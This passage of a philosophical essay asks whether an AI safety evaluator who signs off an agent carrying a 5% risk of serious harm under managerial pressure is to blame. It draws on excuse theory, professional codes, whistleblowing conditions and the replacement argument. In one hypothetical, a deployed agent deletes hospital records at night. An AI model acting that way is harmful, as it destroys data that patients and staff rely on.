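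Estlund takes this further step himself, using the example of the Skywalk, a glass-floored platform over the Grand Canyon, four thousand feet above the river. Suppose a man can save several lives only by crossing a glass bridge at that height, but he cannot bring himself to step onto it. Estlund thinks the man's fear reduces his blame somewhat, even if he still had a duty to cross. So some incapacities excuse, but Estlund insists that this is not because they are common. If Bill asks to be excused instead of denying that he has a duty, it still makes no difference how many others are like him.

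The fear of heights can excuse because it need not show a lack of concern for the people in danger. The man wants to save them, but the fear stops him. Estlund then supposes that the man could cross to save a cat but not a person, or could cross only for someone of his own race. He is still afraid of heights, but his failure now also reflects what he cares about, so the fear no longer excuses him. Estlund compares him to a doctor who cannot bring himself to work four extra hours a week to help a dozen more patients, but who would gladly work them for slightly more money, as long as it was more than others got.

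This seems right about selfishness. If a man fails to help because he cares too little about other people, offering that as his excuse repeats the accusation. The evaluator looks more like the doctor than the man at the bridge. If her shares had vested last month, she might well have refused on Friday, in which case the financial cost of refusing held her back.

But caring about money is not always a sign of caring too little about others. The evaluator might be saving for an operation for her father. Estlund does not say how much partiality towards oneself and one's family is compatible with proper concern for everyone else, only that there can be too much. He also allows that a supposed duty may be unreasonably demanding. He thinks that if parents may refuse to hand over their babies to a state nursery, the reason cannot be that parents typically feel attached to their babies. He suggests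 that it may be permissible to feel and act on that attachment however few parents did. Likewise, if her father's operation helps the evaluator's case, it must be because it is a good reason to need the money, not because most people in her position would have wanted the money too.

### A fair opportunity to refuse

Brink begins from blame rather than duty. He holds that it is fair to blame someone only if she had a fair opportunity to avoid doing wrong. This requires normative competence, meaning she can respond to moral reasons, and situational control, meaning she has a reasonable alternative.

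People can lose the ability to act on their own judgement in several ways. Brink's examples include paralysing fear, clinical depression, and brain damage like that of Phineas Gage, a nineteenth-century railway worker who struggled to do what he thought he should after an explosion drove an iron bar through his skull. People can also lose the ability to notice that anything is wrong. *Responsibility and Situationism* gives the example of a pilot who is short of oxygen. To correct his course, he would have to realise that his mind was failing, but the lack of oxygen makes that hard to recognise.

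On Brink's account, a person who has these abilities is not excused for failing to use them. If that failure were an excuse, every wrongdoer would have one, since everyone who does wrong has failed to respond to some moral reason. Brink therefore thinks the psychology experiments behind Doris and Murphy's argument show less than Doris and Murphy suppose, since people who behaved badly in them may have been able to do better, just as a golfer who misses a putt may have been able to hole it.

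Brink suggests judging whether a golfer could have holed a putt by asking how he would have done in slightly different circumstances. One success or failure proves little, because bad golfers sink lucky putts and Tiger Woods misses easy ones. The differences also have to be modest and familiar, so it doesn't help to ask whether the golfer would have holed it if he had first become as good as Tiger Woods. For the evaluator, modest differences might be an extra day, a colleague asking her to explain the 5% aloud, or a short conversation with one of the agent's users. If she would have refused in most of these cases, she was probably able to refuse on Friday. The evidence is not conclusive, because even a small change might restore an ability that the pressure had taken away. But a small change is less likely to do so than the presence of a government inspector in her office, the example Piovarchy's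 argument brought to mind.

Brink accepts that battle can damage a soldier's competence. In what he calls hot combat, soldiers trained to obey make life-and-death decisions in an instant, with poor information, amid noise and filth. He thinks these conditions can fully or partly excuse some wrongs, such as misjudging how much force to use or mistaking a civilian for a fighter. They do not excuse acts that anyone could see were wrong, such as shooting prisoners.

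Brink doubts that the excuse extends much further. In warm combat, soldiers who have been fighting do wrong away from the immediate battle, as at My Lai, or at Haditha in Iraq, where US Marines killed 24 unarmed civilians in 2005. In cold combat, soldiers do wrong far from the fighting, as the guards did at Abu Ghraib. Doris and Murphy would usually grant a full excuse in both kinds of case. Brink objects that their argument depends on the conditions of battle, so it must weaken as those conditions fade. He also thinks that people who claim an excuse should have to prove it, as defendants generally do in criminal law, whereas Doris and Murphy would presume that soldiers have one.

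A release meeting is closest to cold combat. The evaluator has had weeks to study the agent, she is in no physical danger, and she can ask for an hour to think. She may well be tired, and her colleagues' signatures may make her doubt herself, but these pressures are milder than those soldiers face. Other decisions about AI systems are closer to hot combat. Suppose an agent already in use starts deleting hospital records at three in the morning, and an engineer has ten minutes to decide whether to install an untested fix. If she installs it and makes things worse, Brink's reasons for excusing soldiers in battle apply to her fairly well.

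The evaluator might instead claim that she lacked situational control. Brink allows that a hard choice can excuse even when no other person forced it, so she may have an excuse even if no one explicitly threatened her. In a note to the published article, Brink adds that a substantial threat too small to justify a wrong may still excuse it if the pressure was more than a person "could or should be expected to resist".

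Pressure may excuse a person because it was more than she could resist, as when she panicked, or because it was more than anyone should have to resist, as when she stayed calm but would have lost everything. The evaluator's loss of some shares seems to fit neither excuse.

### What she cared about, and how hard it was

In a 2009 reply to Doris and Murphy, Matthew Talbert argues that we can blame soldiers for atrocities even if their situation impaired their competence. He and Jessica Wolfendale develop this view in their book *War Crimes* (2019). A soldier who kills villagers because he has come to think that their lives do not matter expresses an attitude that they and their families have good reason to resent. Talbert and Wolfendale think it matters much less whether his training and circumstances left him able to see that the attitude was wrong.

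Brink would disagree about a soldier who could not see that the act was wrong, but the two accounts agree about the evaluator because she can see the danger. The pressure also worked on her through things she cared about. People feel pressure from a launch date because they mind missing it, and from shares that are about to vest because they want the money. By signing, she treated these things as more important than avoiding a 5% risk of serious harm to people she had never met.

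Someone might object that one signature is poor evidence of what a person cares about, since the evaluator may have slept badly all weekend. Brink notes that most of the obedient subjects in Milgram's shock experiments were visibly distressed, and he suggests that they may have been compassionate people whose deference to authority outweighed their compassion. If the evaluator was distressed too, she did care more than Bill does. But her distress also shows that she understood what she was doing, which makes it awkward to offer as an excuse.

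Dana Nelkin, who developed the fair-opportunity account with Brink, argues in *Difficulty and Degrees of Moral Praiseworthiness and Blameworthiness* (2016) that blame comes in degrees and depends partly on how difficult it was to do the right thing and how much sacrifice it required. On this view, pressure can reduce an engineer's blame without excusing her. Suppose one evaluator would lose a year's pay by refusing to sign and another would lose nothing. If both sign, they do the same wrong, but the first is less to blame.

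This mitigation is limited, because a person can have a good partial excuse and still be very much to blame. On Brink's account, the blame a person deserves is proportional to the wrongness of her act multiplied by her degree of responsibility for it. Nobody can measure these things so precisely, but suppose approving an agent that might make its users lose a day's work has a wrongness of 10, and approving one that might kill them has a wrongness of 100. Someone who is fully responsible for the first approval deserves 10 units of blame, while someone whose responsibility for the second is reduced by half deserves 50.

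Letting every kind of difficulty reduce blame also creates a problem. Bill finds it hard to take his rubbish out because he is selfish. If that reduced his blame, the most selfish people would be the least to blame for their selfishness. It seems better to count only the difficulty that someone with proper concern for others would also have faced. Such a person would still hate to quarrel with her manager and worry about losing her job, so these difficulties can reduce the evaluator's blame somewhat, but finding it hard to put strangers ahead of a bonus cannot.

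Talbert and Wolfendale need not reject this sort of mitigation. The more a person would lose by refusing to sign, the less disregard she shows by signing. Signing at gunpoint reveals little about how much she cares for the people at risk, since nearly any decent person might do the same to stay alive, but signing to avoid an awkward lunch reveals a great deal.

### The Erdemović case

Dražen Erdemović was 23 when his unit received orders to shoot busloads of men and boys from Srebrenica. He said that when he objected, his commander told him to hand over his rifle and line up with the victims. If that is true, he would have been killed for refusing. He thought he had killed about 70 people.

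In 1997 the Yugoslavia tribunal's appeals judges rejected duress as a complete defence in Erdemović's case by three votes to two. Two of the majority, Gabrielle Kirk McDonald and Lal Chand Vohrah, argued that the law should protect the innocent as strongly as it can, and that soldiers should show more fortitude than civilians. They thought a court could take the threat into account by reducing the sentence. Erdemović pleaded guilty again, this time to a war crime, and in 1998 new trial judges treated the duress as a mitigating factor and sentenced him to five years, down from his original ten.

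Judge Antonio Cassese dissented. He agreed that duress would rarely excuse killing, because the killer usually saves himself by taking someone else's life. But if these victims were going to die whatever Erdemović did, his refusal would only have added his own death to theirs. Cassese held that the law should rest on what society can reasonably expect of people, and that it must not treat them as criminals for failing to be martyrs.

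"Reasonably expect" can mean two things. If Cassese meant that most soldiers would have fired, Estlund's queue counts against his argument. If he meant that nobody may fairly demand that a man die when his death will save no one, it does not matter how many soldiers would have fired. This second argument is much better, and it holds even though Erdemović was able to refuse, as he did later that day when he would not help kill several hundred more men in the village of Pilica. Some of his comrades backed him, and he survived.

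### Telling an excuse from an unrealistic standard

Two questions help to separate an excuse from a standard that is merely hard to meet:

1. If she had tried to refuse and had kept trying, would she have managed it?
2. Could anyone fairly have asked her to bear the cost of refusing, given what signing put at risk?

If the answer to either question is no, she is not to blame. If both answers are yes, she could have met the standard by making a sacrifice that others could fairly ask of her, so she has no full excuse. She may still deserve less blame, depending on how hard it would have been to refuse for someone who cared enough about the people at risk. The number of people who would have signed does not affect either answer, though it may be a reason to look more closely at the first question. For Erdemović, the first answer is yes and the second is plausibly no.

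For the evaluator, the first answer is almost certainly yes, since she only had to leave a form unsigned. Suppose she always loses her composure in front of this manager. The philosopher Alfred Mele, whom Brink cites, distinguishes desires a person can conquer from desires she can get around. Just as an alcoholic who cannot resist a drink may still be able to pour his whisky away in the morning, an evaluator who cannot say no in the meeting may still be able to say it by email on Thursday night.

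Another check is to keep the pressure the same and change who is at risk. If she would have refused if an old friend were one of the agent's first users, the pressure had not made her unable to refuse. This check can mislead if the change is too drastic. A man might force himself across a glass bridge for his own son and still have some excuse for failing to cross it for a stranger.

The second answer depends on the size of the risks. Suppose her shares are worth $100,000, and refusing gives her a one in five chance of losing her job before they vest. Refusing then costs her $20,000 on average. If "serious harm" means ten deaths, a 5% chance of it is half a death on average. It does not seem unfair to ask someone to accept an average loss of $20,000 to prevent that, especially someone whose job is to stop unsafe releases. So she is to blame, though a little less than if she had signed with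 nothing to lose.

The second answer could be different if the facts were different. Suppose her visa depends on her job, losing the job would interrupt her daughter's cancer treatment, and the worst the agent could do is lose a day of its users' work. Few people would think it fair to ask her to refuse, and she might even be justified in signing. If the agent could kill people, her daughter's illness would still be a reason to blame her less, but it is much harder to believe it would clear her of blame.

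## The case for a duty to refuse

The evaluator needs an excuse only if she did wrong by signing, and she did wrong only if she had a duty to refuse. Refusing here means declining to do her own part in the release. She could leave the form blank without resigning or telling anyone outside the company. There are three main grounds for thinking she had this duty, and some apply to more cases than others.

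### Harm, reliance and the promise in a signature

Everyone has a duty not to help cause serious harm, whatever their job. A lorry driver who thinks a tank will leak poison should not deliver it to a school, even if he has no qualification in chemistry. The evaluator has the same duty, because she helps release the agent to users by signing. The duty cannot forbid every risk, since even driving to work puts other people in some danger. Its strength depends on how likely and how bad the harm is, whether the people at risk have agreed to it, and what good the release would do.

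The duty to refuse concerns the engineer's own actions. Most people think it is worse to help cause a harm than to fail to prevent one, so she has a stronger reason not to sign off on deployment than to call a newspaper. The duty doesn't settle how much she is to blame for a small contribution to what others do, which is the problem of complicity.

Another ground for a duty to refuse applies only to people whose expertise the public relies on. The textbook chapter *Ethics & Professional Responsibility* gives the example of someone untrained in structural engineering, who cannot tell whether a bridge is safe and has to trust the people who designed and inspected it. In return for this trust, engineers must put the public's welfare ahead of their company's finances in their professional judgements, just as a doctor must put her patient's health ahead of the hospital's finances. An engineer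 is therefore supposed to give a risk to strangers priority over a launch date, whereas an ordinary employee may weigh the two against each other.

Like the people crossing the bridge, the agent's users cannot inspect what they rely on. But the chapter also treats self-regulation as a mark of a profession, and AI engineering has no body that decides who may practise. The evaluator still seems to have a professional duty, because the duty comes from the users' reliance on her, and they rely on her whether or not such a body could expel her.

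Finally, by signing a release form, the evaluator tells everyone who depends on it that she approves. If the form reads "I consider this system safe to release", she has signed a statement she believes to be false, which is wrong even if the agent never hurts anyone. By taking the job, she also promised to withhold approval from unsafe systems. Even if the company could release her from that promise, her manager is only one employee, and the company's rule still requires genuine approval. Customers who know about the rule rely on it too, and the manager cannot waive it on their behalf.

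Much depends on the form's wording. If her signature certifies only that she ran the tests and reported the results accurately, she can sign truthfully with "5%" written above her name. She would then have a duty to refuse only if the harm or the public's reliance on her created one.

### What the professional codes require

The code of the National Society of Professional Engineers, an American body, requires engineers to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". If someone overrules an engineer's judgement in circumstances that endanger life or property, she must notify her employer or client and "such other authority as may be appropriate". She may not sign plans that fall short of applicable engineering standards, and if her employer insists that she do so, she must notify the proper authorities and withdraw from the project.

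For an AI evaluator, the rule against signing is weaker than it looks, because it depends on applicable standards and the field has few that everyone accepts. The duty to notify does not depend on such standards, but it is narrower than it used to be. An earlier wording, quoted in NSPE's *Duty of Government Engineer*, also covered dangers to the public's health or welfare. That wording might have covered an agent that humiliated its users without injuring them or costing them money, but the present one perhaps does not.

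The society's ethics board applied these rules to an engineer who was asked to approve a permit and first checked with the state licensing board whether approving it could break the law. NSPE found his conduct appropriate. In another case, an engineer warned a town supervisor about a danger, and the supervisor agreed to look into it but did nothing. NSPE held that there is "no black and white standard" for how far the engineer's duty then extends. An engineer therefore clearly has to give a first warning, but what she must do after that depends on the facts.

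The Association for Computing Machinery, an international society for computing professionals, addresses work closer to the evaluator's. ACM (2018) calls for "extraordinary care" with machine learning systems. Members should frequently reassess any system whose future risks they cannot reliably predict, "or it should not be deployed". A company could meet that requirement by promising weekly reviews after launch, so the clause does not rule out a release on Monday. More demanding clauses require computing professionals to report signs of risk. If leaders do not act, it "may be necessary to 'blow the whistle'", although careless reporting can also do harm. Professionals should also resist inducements to neglect the serious consequences of poor work, and shares that vest in two months are such an inducement.

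The same code allows people to build systems that harm someone on purpose, provided they ensure the harm is ethically justified. Becker (2018), in *An analysis of Principle 1.2*, objects that this condones intentional harm too broadly, because the people responsible do not have to seek a justification from anyone else. The objection does not apply directly here, because any harm from the agent would be unintended. But the evaluator's company has a similar problem if the people who want to launch also decide whether 5% is acceptable.

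The strictest rule on approval is in the IEEE Computer Society's *Code of Ethics*, which a joint task force with ACM wrote for software engineers in 1999. Engineers may approve software "only if they have a well-founded belief that it is safe". The burden of proof is therefore on those who want to release it, and an evaluator who has no idea whether an agent is dangerous must refuse to approve it. The acceptable probability of harm again depends on how bad the harm would be, because nobody could ever approve anything if "safe" meant free of all risk.

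This code also forbids managers to ask an engineer to do anything inconsistent with it or to punish anyone for expressing ethical concerns. If signing would break the code, the evaluator's manager had already broken it by asking her to sign. How the code applies is open to argument, however, because engineers need follow each clause only "as appropriate" and, according to its preamble, the code is not a simple algorithm for making decisions.

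### Whom the codes bind

NSPE expects its members to follow its code. Some states also impose similar legal duties on the engineers they register. For example, the Indiana Administrative Code's *Public safety, health, and welfare* (1980) requires engineers to tell their employer what could happen, and to notify other proper authorities as appropriate, when their judgement is overruled and public safety is at stake. ACM enforces its code against its own members, including members of its special interest groups. The joint software engineering code is addressed to anyone who claims or hopes to be a software engineer, but that doesn't by itself make it enforceable against them.

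Most AI engineers hold no engineering licence, and the evaluator may not belong to any of these societies. If she does not, they cannot discipline her. In a letter printed with the 2018 code, ACM's president calls the code "a contract among ourselves as professionals", and someone who never joined ACM has not agreed to that contract.

An engineer who never agreed to a professional code still has a duty not to help cause serious harm and a duty not to sign false statements, because those duties existed before anyone wrote a code. For non-members, the codes are useful evidence of what careful people in the field expect of one another. An engineer can also cite them to her manager rather than appealing only to her own conscience.

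In *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (Washington University Law Review, 2025), Sharma argues that harmful AI comes from engineers who either do not know how to build better systems or have been told not to. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for instance, developers produced hundreds of AI tools for hospitals, some of them in four weeks, and later reviews found basic errors in how the developers had trained or tested the tools. Sharma would require a licence to build commercial AI products. Engineers would write technical and ethical standards for each domain, and professional tribunals could discipline those who did not meet them.

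At present, refusing puts the evaluator's livelihood at risk. If she held a licence and could lose it by signing, she would also have a financial reason to refuse, and so would any licensed colleague whom the manager asked to sign instead. Sharma expects engineers to refuse orders to build more and faster when obeying would risk malpractice.

The legal scholar Bryan Choi, whom Sharma discusses, doubts that a professional standard of care suits AI engineers, because their field is new and has not agreed on standards. Sharma replies that these are reasons to create a profession, which would force the field to mature. That may be right in the long run, but it leaves open what a tribunal should do in the meantime. If half the field's experts would release an agent with a 5% risk and half would not, a tribunal that punished the evaluator for signing would be enforcing one side's opinion. A smaller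 reform could license only the people who sign release forms and start with rules that few would dispute, such as a ban on certifying a test that nobody ran. Licensing also lets existing practitioners keep competitors out, a risk Sharma acknowledges and tries to limit.

### Whether reading a code changes decisions

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill ran an experiment with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers for *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018). They asked each participant to imagine being a lead developer at a new company and, in each of 11 situations, to choose between two actions or answer "unsure". They told about half of the participants, chosen at random, that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. They told the rest that it rested on the ACM code and showed them a short version with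 a link to the full text.

The code made no statistically significant difference in any of the 11 situations, for students or for professionals. One situation resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software made diesel cars run cleaner when it detected an official test. The response counts imply that 21 of the 49 professionals who saw the code were willing to write such software, compared with 21 of the 56 who did not.

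Codes may still be useful despite this result. The researchers point out that their sample may have been too small to detect an effect, and that they measured intentions rather than actions. The comparison group had also just heard that the company had strong ethical standards, so the experiment tested whether a code adds anything to a general reminder to be ethical. Nobody in the experiment was under pressure, and a code that does little for someone answering a questionnaire might still help an engineer who has already decided to refuse and needs a reason her manager will accept.

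More encouragingly, none of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal afterwards had agreed to write the cheating software. Students who did not mention it were significantly more willing. The researchers did not control who knew about the scandal, so the students who mentioned it may simply have been more careful people. Still, a company might do better to tell its evaluators about a disaster than to send them a list of principles.

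None of this affects whether the duty exists. Developers who ignore a code show at most that its standard is unrealistic.

### Superior orders

"My manager told me to" is a version of the defence that German defendants used at Nuremberg after the Second World War, when they pleaded that they had followed orders. In 1950 the United Nations' International Law Commission set out the principles behind the tribunal's judgment. Under Principle IV, an order does not relieve a person of responsibility "provided a moral choice was in fact possible to him".

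The clause about moral choice is vague. Read literally, it would excuse almost no one, since a soldier can nearly always refuse an order, even if he would be shot for it. It is more plausible to read the clause as Cassese did, so that a soldier's guilt depends on what others could fairly expect of him. On either reading, an order alone is not an excuse, though a threat behind it might be.

The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, is slightly more lenient. Article 33 allows a person to plead a superior's order, military or civilian, only if all of these conditions hold:

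- He had a legal obligation to obey.
- He did not know that the order was unlawful.
- The order was not manifestly unlawful.

Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful, so the plea of superior orders mainly helps people accused of war crimes.

The analogy with an employer is limited, because these rules apply to some of the worst crimes, while signing a release form is usually legal. The rules cannot show that the evaluator did wrong, but they do suggest that if she did, her manager's instruction is no excuse. She has less excuse than a soldier because she can resign, while a soldier can be imprisoned for disobeying. Soldiers also often have to trust that their commanders know more than they do, whereas the evaluator's manager depends on her to find out whether the agent is safe.

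A manager can properly tell an evaluator which tests to run and when to finish them, but not what to conclude. If the manager could dictate her conclusion, the company would gain nothing by asking for her signature. An instruction to approve the agent helps excuse her only if it comes with a new reason to think the agent safe and she lowers her estimate of the risk.

### The steps open to an engineer

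An engineer who thinks a system is unsafe can do several things about it:

1. She can object, by telling her manager that she thinks the agent is unsafe and why.
2. She can record her dissent, by putting the 5% and her reasons in writing where the people deciding on the release will read them.
3. She can decline to sign off.
4. She can resign.
5. She can disclose the danger to someone outside the company, such as a regulator or a journalist.

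The first two require the least sacrifice from her, and she should take them even when the risk is fairly small. But neither is a refusal. An evaluator who objects angrily by email and signs later that day has still contributed to the release, though she has given her superiors a chance to stop it, and they can no longer claim that they did not know.

Resigning can achieve less than refusing and staying. If the engineer leaves without explaining why, her manager can hand the form to someone who has never seen her test results. Under NSPE's code, an engineer should withdraw from the project, which at a large company might only mean moving to another team. She has a duty to resign only if staying would make her contribute to the harm in some other way.

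Disclosure needs more justification than the other steps because it affects people besides her. It can expose her colleagues to blame, reveal her employer's secrets and, if she is mistaken, alarm the public needlessly. NSPE's code forbids engineers to reveal information without their employer's consent unless the law or the code authorises it. ACM's code allows members to disclose confidential evidence that someone has broken the law or the code, but only to appropriate authorities. Both rules are reasons to go to a regulator before a newspaper.

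In an NSPE case, one engineer took most of these steps. He rejected a shipment, and his supervisor overruled him. He then took his concerns to senior management, and the supervisor fired him for insubordination. According to NSPE, he went to a federal agency only after he was fired, reporting that the company was endangering the public.

### When an engineer may or must go outside the company

The philosopher Richard De George proposed the best-known conditions for whistleblowing in his textbook *Business Ethics*. In his view, an employee may go public if:

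1. the company's product or policy will do serious and considerable harm to the public;
2. she has reported the danger to her immediate superior; and
3. if that achieved nothing, she has tried the company's other channels, going as far as the board if necessary.

She has a duty to go public only if two more conditions hold:

4. she has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer; and
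5. she has good reason to think that going public will bring about the necessary changes, and the chance of success is worth the risk to her.

The last condition reflects how badly companies and colleagues often treat whistleblowers. According to the CIO Wiki entry, people do not have to make huge sacrifices even to protect others' important interests, so nobody has to attempt a disclosure that will probably fail.

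The philosopher Michael Davis objects that De George's conditions do not fit actual whistleblowers. Under these conditions, an employee owes the public disclosure when the personal sacrifice is reasonable, yet many whistleblowers lose their careers. Disclosure must also be able to prevent harm, but some people reveal wrongdoing too late to prevent any, as one engineer did after the space shuttle Challenger exploded. Finally, the employee must have good reason to expect success, which few whistleblowers could have had because they so rarely succeed. If De George is right, hardly any of the people we admire for speaking out had a duty to do so.

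Davis proposes that the point of whistleblowing is to avoid complicity in wrongdoing. An employee must reveal what she has learned through her work if she voluntarily belongs to an organisation that is doing serious moral wrong and her own work will contribute to that wrong unless she speaks. This duty applies only if her beliefs about the wrong and her contribution to it are justified and true, but she does not need to expect success.

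De George can partly reply that, if his conditions are meant only to be sufficient, a disclosure that fails to meet them can still be right. Davis's theory also has a gap. Suppose a payroll clerk finds a memo showing that the agent will probably kill people. Nothing she does contributes to its release, so Davis's theory gives her no duty to tell anyone. But the lives at stake seem to be a good reason for her to speak, so preventing harm must matter as well as avoiding complicity in it.

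### Applying the conditions to the evaluator

On Friday the evaluator meets few of De George's conditions. She has not objected to her manager or approached the board, so she may not yet go public. But his conditions are about telling outsiders, and declining to sign reveals no secrets, so her failure to meet them does not show that she may sign. Requiring an engineer to have proof and a good chance of success before she may leave a form blank would be much too strict.

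Two of the conditions need some adjustment for a case like hers. One requires that the release will cause serious harm. Taken literally, this would rule out almost any warning about an uncertain technology, since an agent with a 5% chance of causing serious harm probably won't cause it. It would be better to require only that the release impose a serious risk. The other condition requires her to try internal channels, and a company could make that impossible by launching before the board next meets. She should have to try only the channels that could act in time.

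What Davis would require depends on what happens after she refuses. If the company follows its own rule, it will not release the agent, so her work will not contribute to a release and she will have nothing to disclose. If it launches on Monday anyway and tells customers that its evaluators have tested the agent, her work helps to mislead them. In that case, if the release is a serious wrong, Davis would require her to speak out even if no regulator is likely to act, while De George would permit her to speak out but not require it. It seems fair to ask her to send a regulator a short report even if it will probably fail, but not to ask her to end her career for the same small chance of success. Whether reporting would end her career may depend on whether a statute protects her.

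The size and the probability of the harm should both affect which step the engineer takes. In the earlier example, the release has a 5% chance of causing ten deaths, or half a death on average. If her refusal stops the release, she prevents all of that harm. A report to a regulator with a one in five chance of stopping the release prevents a tenth of a death on average. If the chance of ten deaths were 50%, the same report would prevent one death on average, and the regulator would also be more likely to believe her.

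Low probabilities cause another problem for disclosure. If 20 evaluators each raised the alarm over a 5% risk and all 20 releases stopped, on average only one of the agents would have done serious harm. The other 19 alarms would not have been mistakes, since the risk was real. But they would have cost users something, and a regulator who noticed how rarely disaster followed elsewhere might stop listening. The evaluator therefore needs a larger possible harm, or better evidence, to go outside the company than to withhold her signature. A rough scale might look like this:

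| Worst outcome | Her estimate | What she should do |
|---|---|---|
| Users lose a day's work | 5% | Object and record the risk; sign only if the form lets her state it |
| Several users are badly injured | 5% | Decline to sign and take the matter above her manager |
| Ten people die | 5% | Decline; she may tell a regulator if the company launches anyway |
| Ten people die | 50%, with records that would convince an outsider | Decline; she must tell a regulator if the company will not stop and the regulator could act |

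People will disagree about borderline cases, but the evaluator's is not one of them. If "serious harm" means injuries or deaths, a 5% chance of it is enough to give her a duty not to sign the form on Friday. She can wait to see what the company does without her signature before deciding whether she must also call a regulator.

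## The case that staying and shipping can be right

Some people work at companies that build advanced AI even though they think it could be catastrophic. They think this is right because they believe they do more good by staying than by leaving. If that is true, they have done nothing wrong and need no excuse. The evaluator could likewise claim that signing does more good than refusing to sign.

In September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic in protest, his colleague Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon's warnings. Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him as writing, "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He believed Anthropic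 was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning AI much more capable than people.

Hubinger did not say in that statement why he stays. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* infers that he accepted the argument that stopping would hand the lead to less worried competitors. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher who endorsed Coxon's warning, said he works on safety there "because I hope my work will reduce the chance of" human extinction and similar outcomes.

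Neither man said he had approved the release of a system he thought unsafe. A researcher who looks for flaws in a company's models can think the whole industry reckless without ever approving a release. So a good reason to stay at an AI company may not justify shipping a particular system.

### Influence and access

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made a detailed case for working inside an AI company in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025). He was leaving a grant-making organisation to help design the character of Anthropic's AI model, Claude. He thinks the technology has a double-digit probability of destroying humanity's future, and that no company has an adequate plan for preventing this. He also thinks the medical and economic benefits don't currently justify the risk of building superintelligence. In his view, the only viable justifications for trying appeal to the possibility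 that "someone else will develop it anyways".

Carlsmith argues that leading AI companies can do some useful things better than anyone else, such as studying the most powerful models, publishing evidence of danger that other people will believe, and showing the industry what careful testing looks like. An employee can push her company to do these things. He thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, but his argument doesn't depend on this, since a person can do good work at a harmful company. He accepts that by default an employee strengthens whatever her company is already doing, so she needs some reason to think her own work pushes in a better direction. An evaluator has such a reason if the company fixes the flaws she finds, but not if she mainly makes its launches look respectable.

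Influence is a good reason for the evaluator to stay only if she is willing to use it. If she signs on Friday to keep her seat at the next release meeting, she can give the same reason for signing at that meeting, and at the one after. Her manager will learn that she gives way, so signing may weaken the influence she hoped to protect. Carlsmith is wary of relying on Anthropic to do good things that would badly damage its business. The evaluator could be equally wary of relying on herself, and decide before the next launch what would make her refuse.

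Others argue that people cannot learn to make dangerous AI safe without building it. A September 2026 NDTV article compares this to spaceflight, where engineers can study safety on the ground but cannot really test a craft without going to space. OpenAI applies a version of this argument to releases. It puts out each model, learns from the problems that appear, and tries to fix them in the next one.

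This is a much better argument for building an agent in a laboratory than for selling it. The evaluator can keep studying the agent whether or not the company releases it. She would learn things from real users that she can't learn from her tests, but the company could learn many of them from a small supervised trial with volunteers who know about the 5%. A full release makes all the agent's users test subjects without their consent.

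### The replacement argument

The argument most directly about signing is that someone less careful would sign if the evaluator refused. Suppose her refusal has a 5% chance of blocking the release, in which case the agent harms nobody. Otherwise, her manager gives her job to a less careful successor, who signs and then neglects to monitor the agent after launch. The chance of serious harm is then 5.5%, compared with 5% if she had signed and stayed.

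If she signs, the risk is 5%. If she refuses, it is 0.95 × 5.5%, or about 5.2%. Refusing is slightly worse, even though it is the only choice that could stop the release. If the harm would be ten deaths, signing saves an average of about one life in every 44 such launches.

Refusing becomes the safer choice once its chance of blocking the release exceeds about 9%, because 0.91 × 5.5% is almost exactly 5%. This threshold depends heavily on how much worse the successor would be:

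| Risk under the successor | Refusing is safer if its chance of blocking the release exceeds |
|---|---|
| 5.0% | 0% |
| 5.1% | 2% |
| 5.5% | 9% |
| 7.5% | 33% |
| 10% | 50% |

The first row may be the most realistic when the evaluator's only contribution is to sign the form. The agent is already built, and it will not behave differently because someone else signed. A successor can raise the risk only by doing some later part of the job badly. If the evaluator would keep her job after refusing, and so could still monitor the agent, the replacement argument gives her no reason to sign. The argument better supports taking or keeping a job than approving one release.

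She also has no good way of knowing how likely her refusal is to stop the launch. Suppose the company's records show 20 earlier refusals, of which one stopped a launch. That suggests a 5% chance, but with so few cases the true figure could easily be 1% or 20%. At 1% she should sign, if reducing the risk is all that matters, and at 20% she should refuse. The company's own rule forbids a release without a sign-off, so a 5% estimate is right only if the manager can almost always find someone else to sign. She may know this manager well enough to be sure of that, or she may be guessing.

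Her guesses are also probably biased, because her shares vest in two months. She has a motive to think that refusing would achieve nothing and that her successor would be careless, and both errors favour signing. If she thinks refusing has a 5% chance of blocking the deployment when the chance is 15%, she will sign and accept a 5% risk of harm, when refusing would have lowered that risk to about 4.7%.

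People disagree about how much financial motives matter. One reader of Carlsmith's post asked why he was comfortable taking shares in a company whose safety he might have to judge. An Anthropic employee who holds shares replied that he could not remember ever thinking about them when he argued internally for things that would cost the company money. Another reader answered that people are not aware of everything that influences their decisions, which seems right. The employee's better point was that colleagues and surroundings probably distort people's views more than shares do. If so, an evaluator could give all her shares to charity and still be too ready to believe what her colleagues believe. Carlsmith tries to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave, but he admits that some risk of bias remains.

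The evaluator can protect herself by asking someone with nothing at stake to estimate the numbers, or by signing only if the argument favours it by a wide margin, as it sometimes will. If she knows that the successor plans to switch off the agent's monitoring and double the risk to 10%, refusing is safer only if she has a better than even chance of blocking the release. A modest error in her estimates would then not change which choice is safer, and signing might be the best way to protect users.

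The calculation also leaves out options other than signing or refusing. Suppose she offers to approve a small trial with a 1% risk, and the manager has an even chance of accepting. If he says no, she refuses and the successor signs. The overall risk is then half of 1% plus half of 5.5%, or about 3.3%, which is lower than the risk from either of her original choices. An evaluator who hasn't tried to bargain can't yet say that signing was the least bad option.

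### George the chemist

The philosopher Bernard Williams, in *Against Utilitarianism*, invented the best-known case of this kind. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. He has poor health and small children, and his wife has to work, which is straining the family. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical weapons. George says he opposes chemical warfare. The older man replies that the laboratory will carry on without him, and that if George refuses, the job will go to someone with no such scruples, who would probably pursue the research with more enthusiasm.

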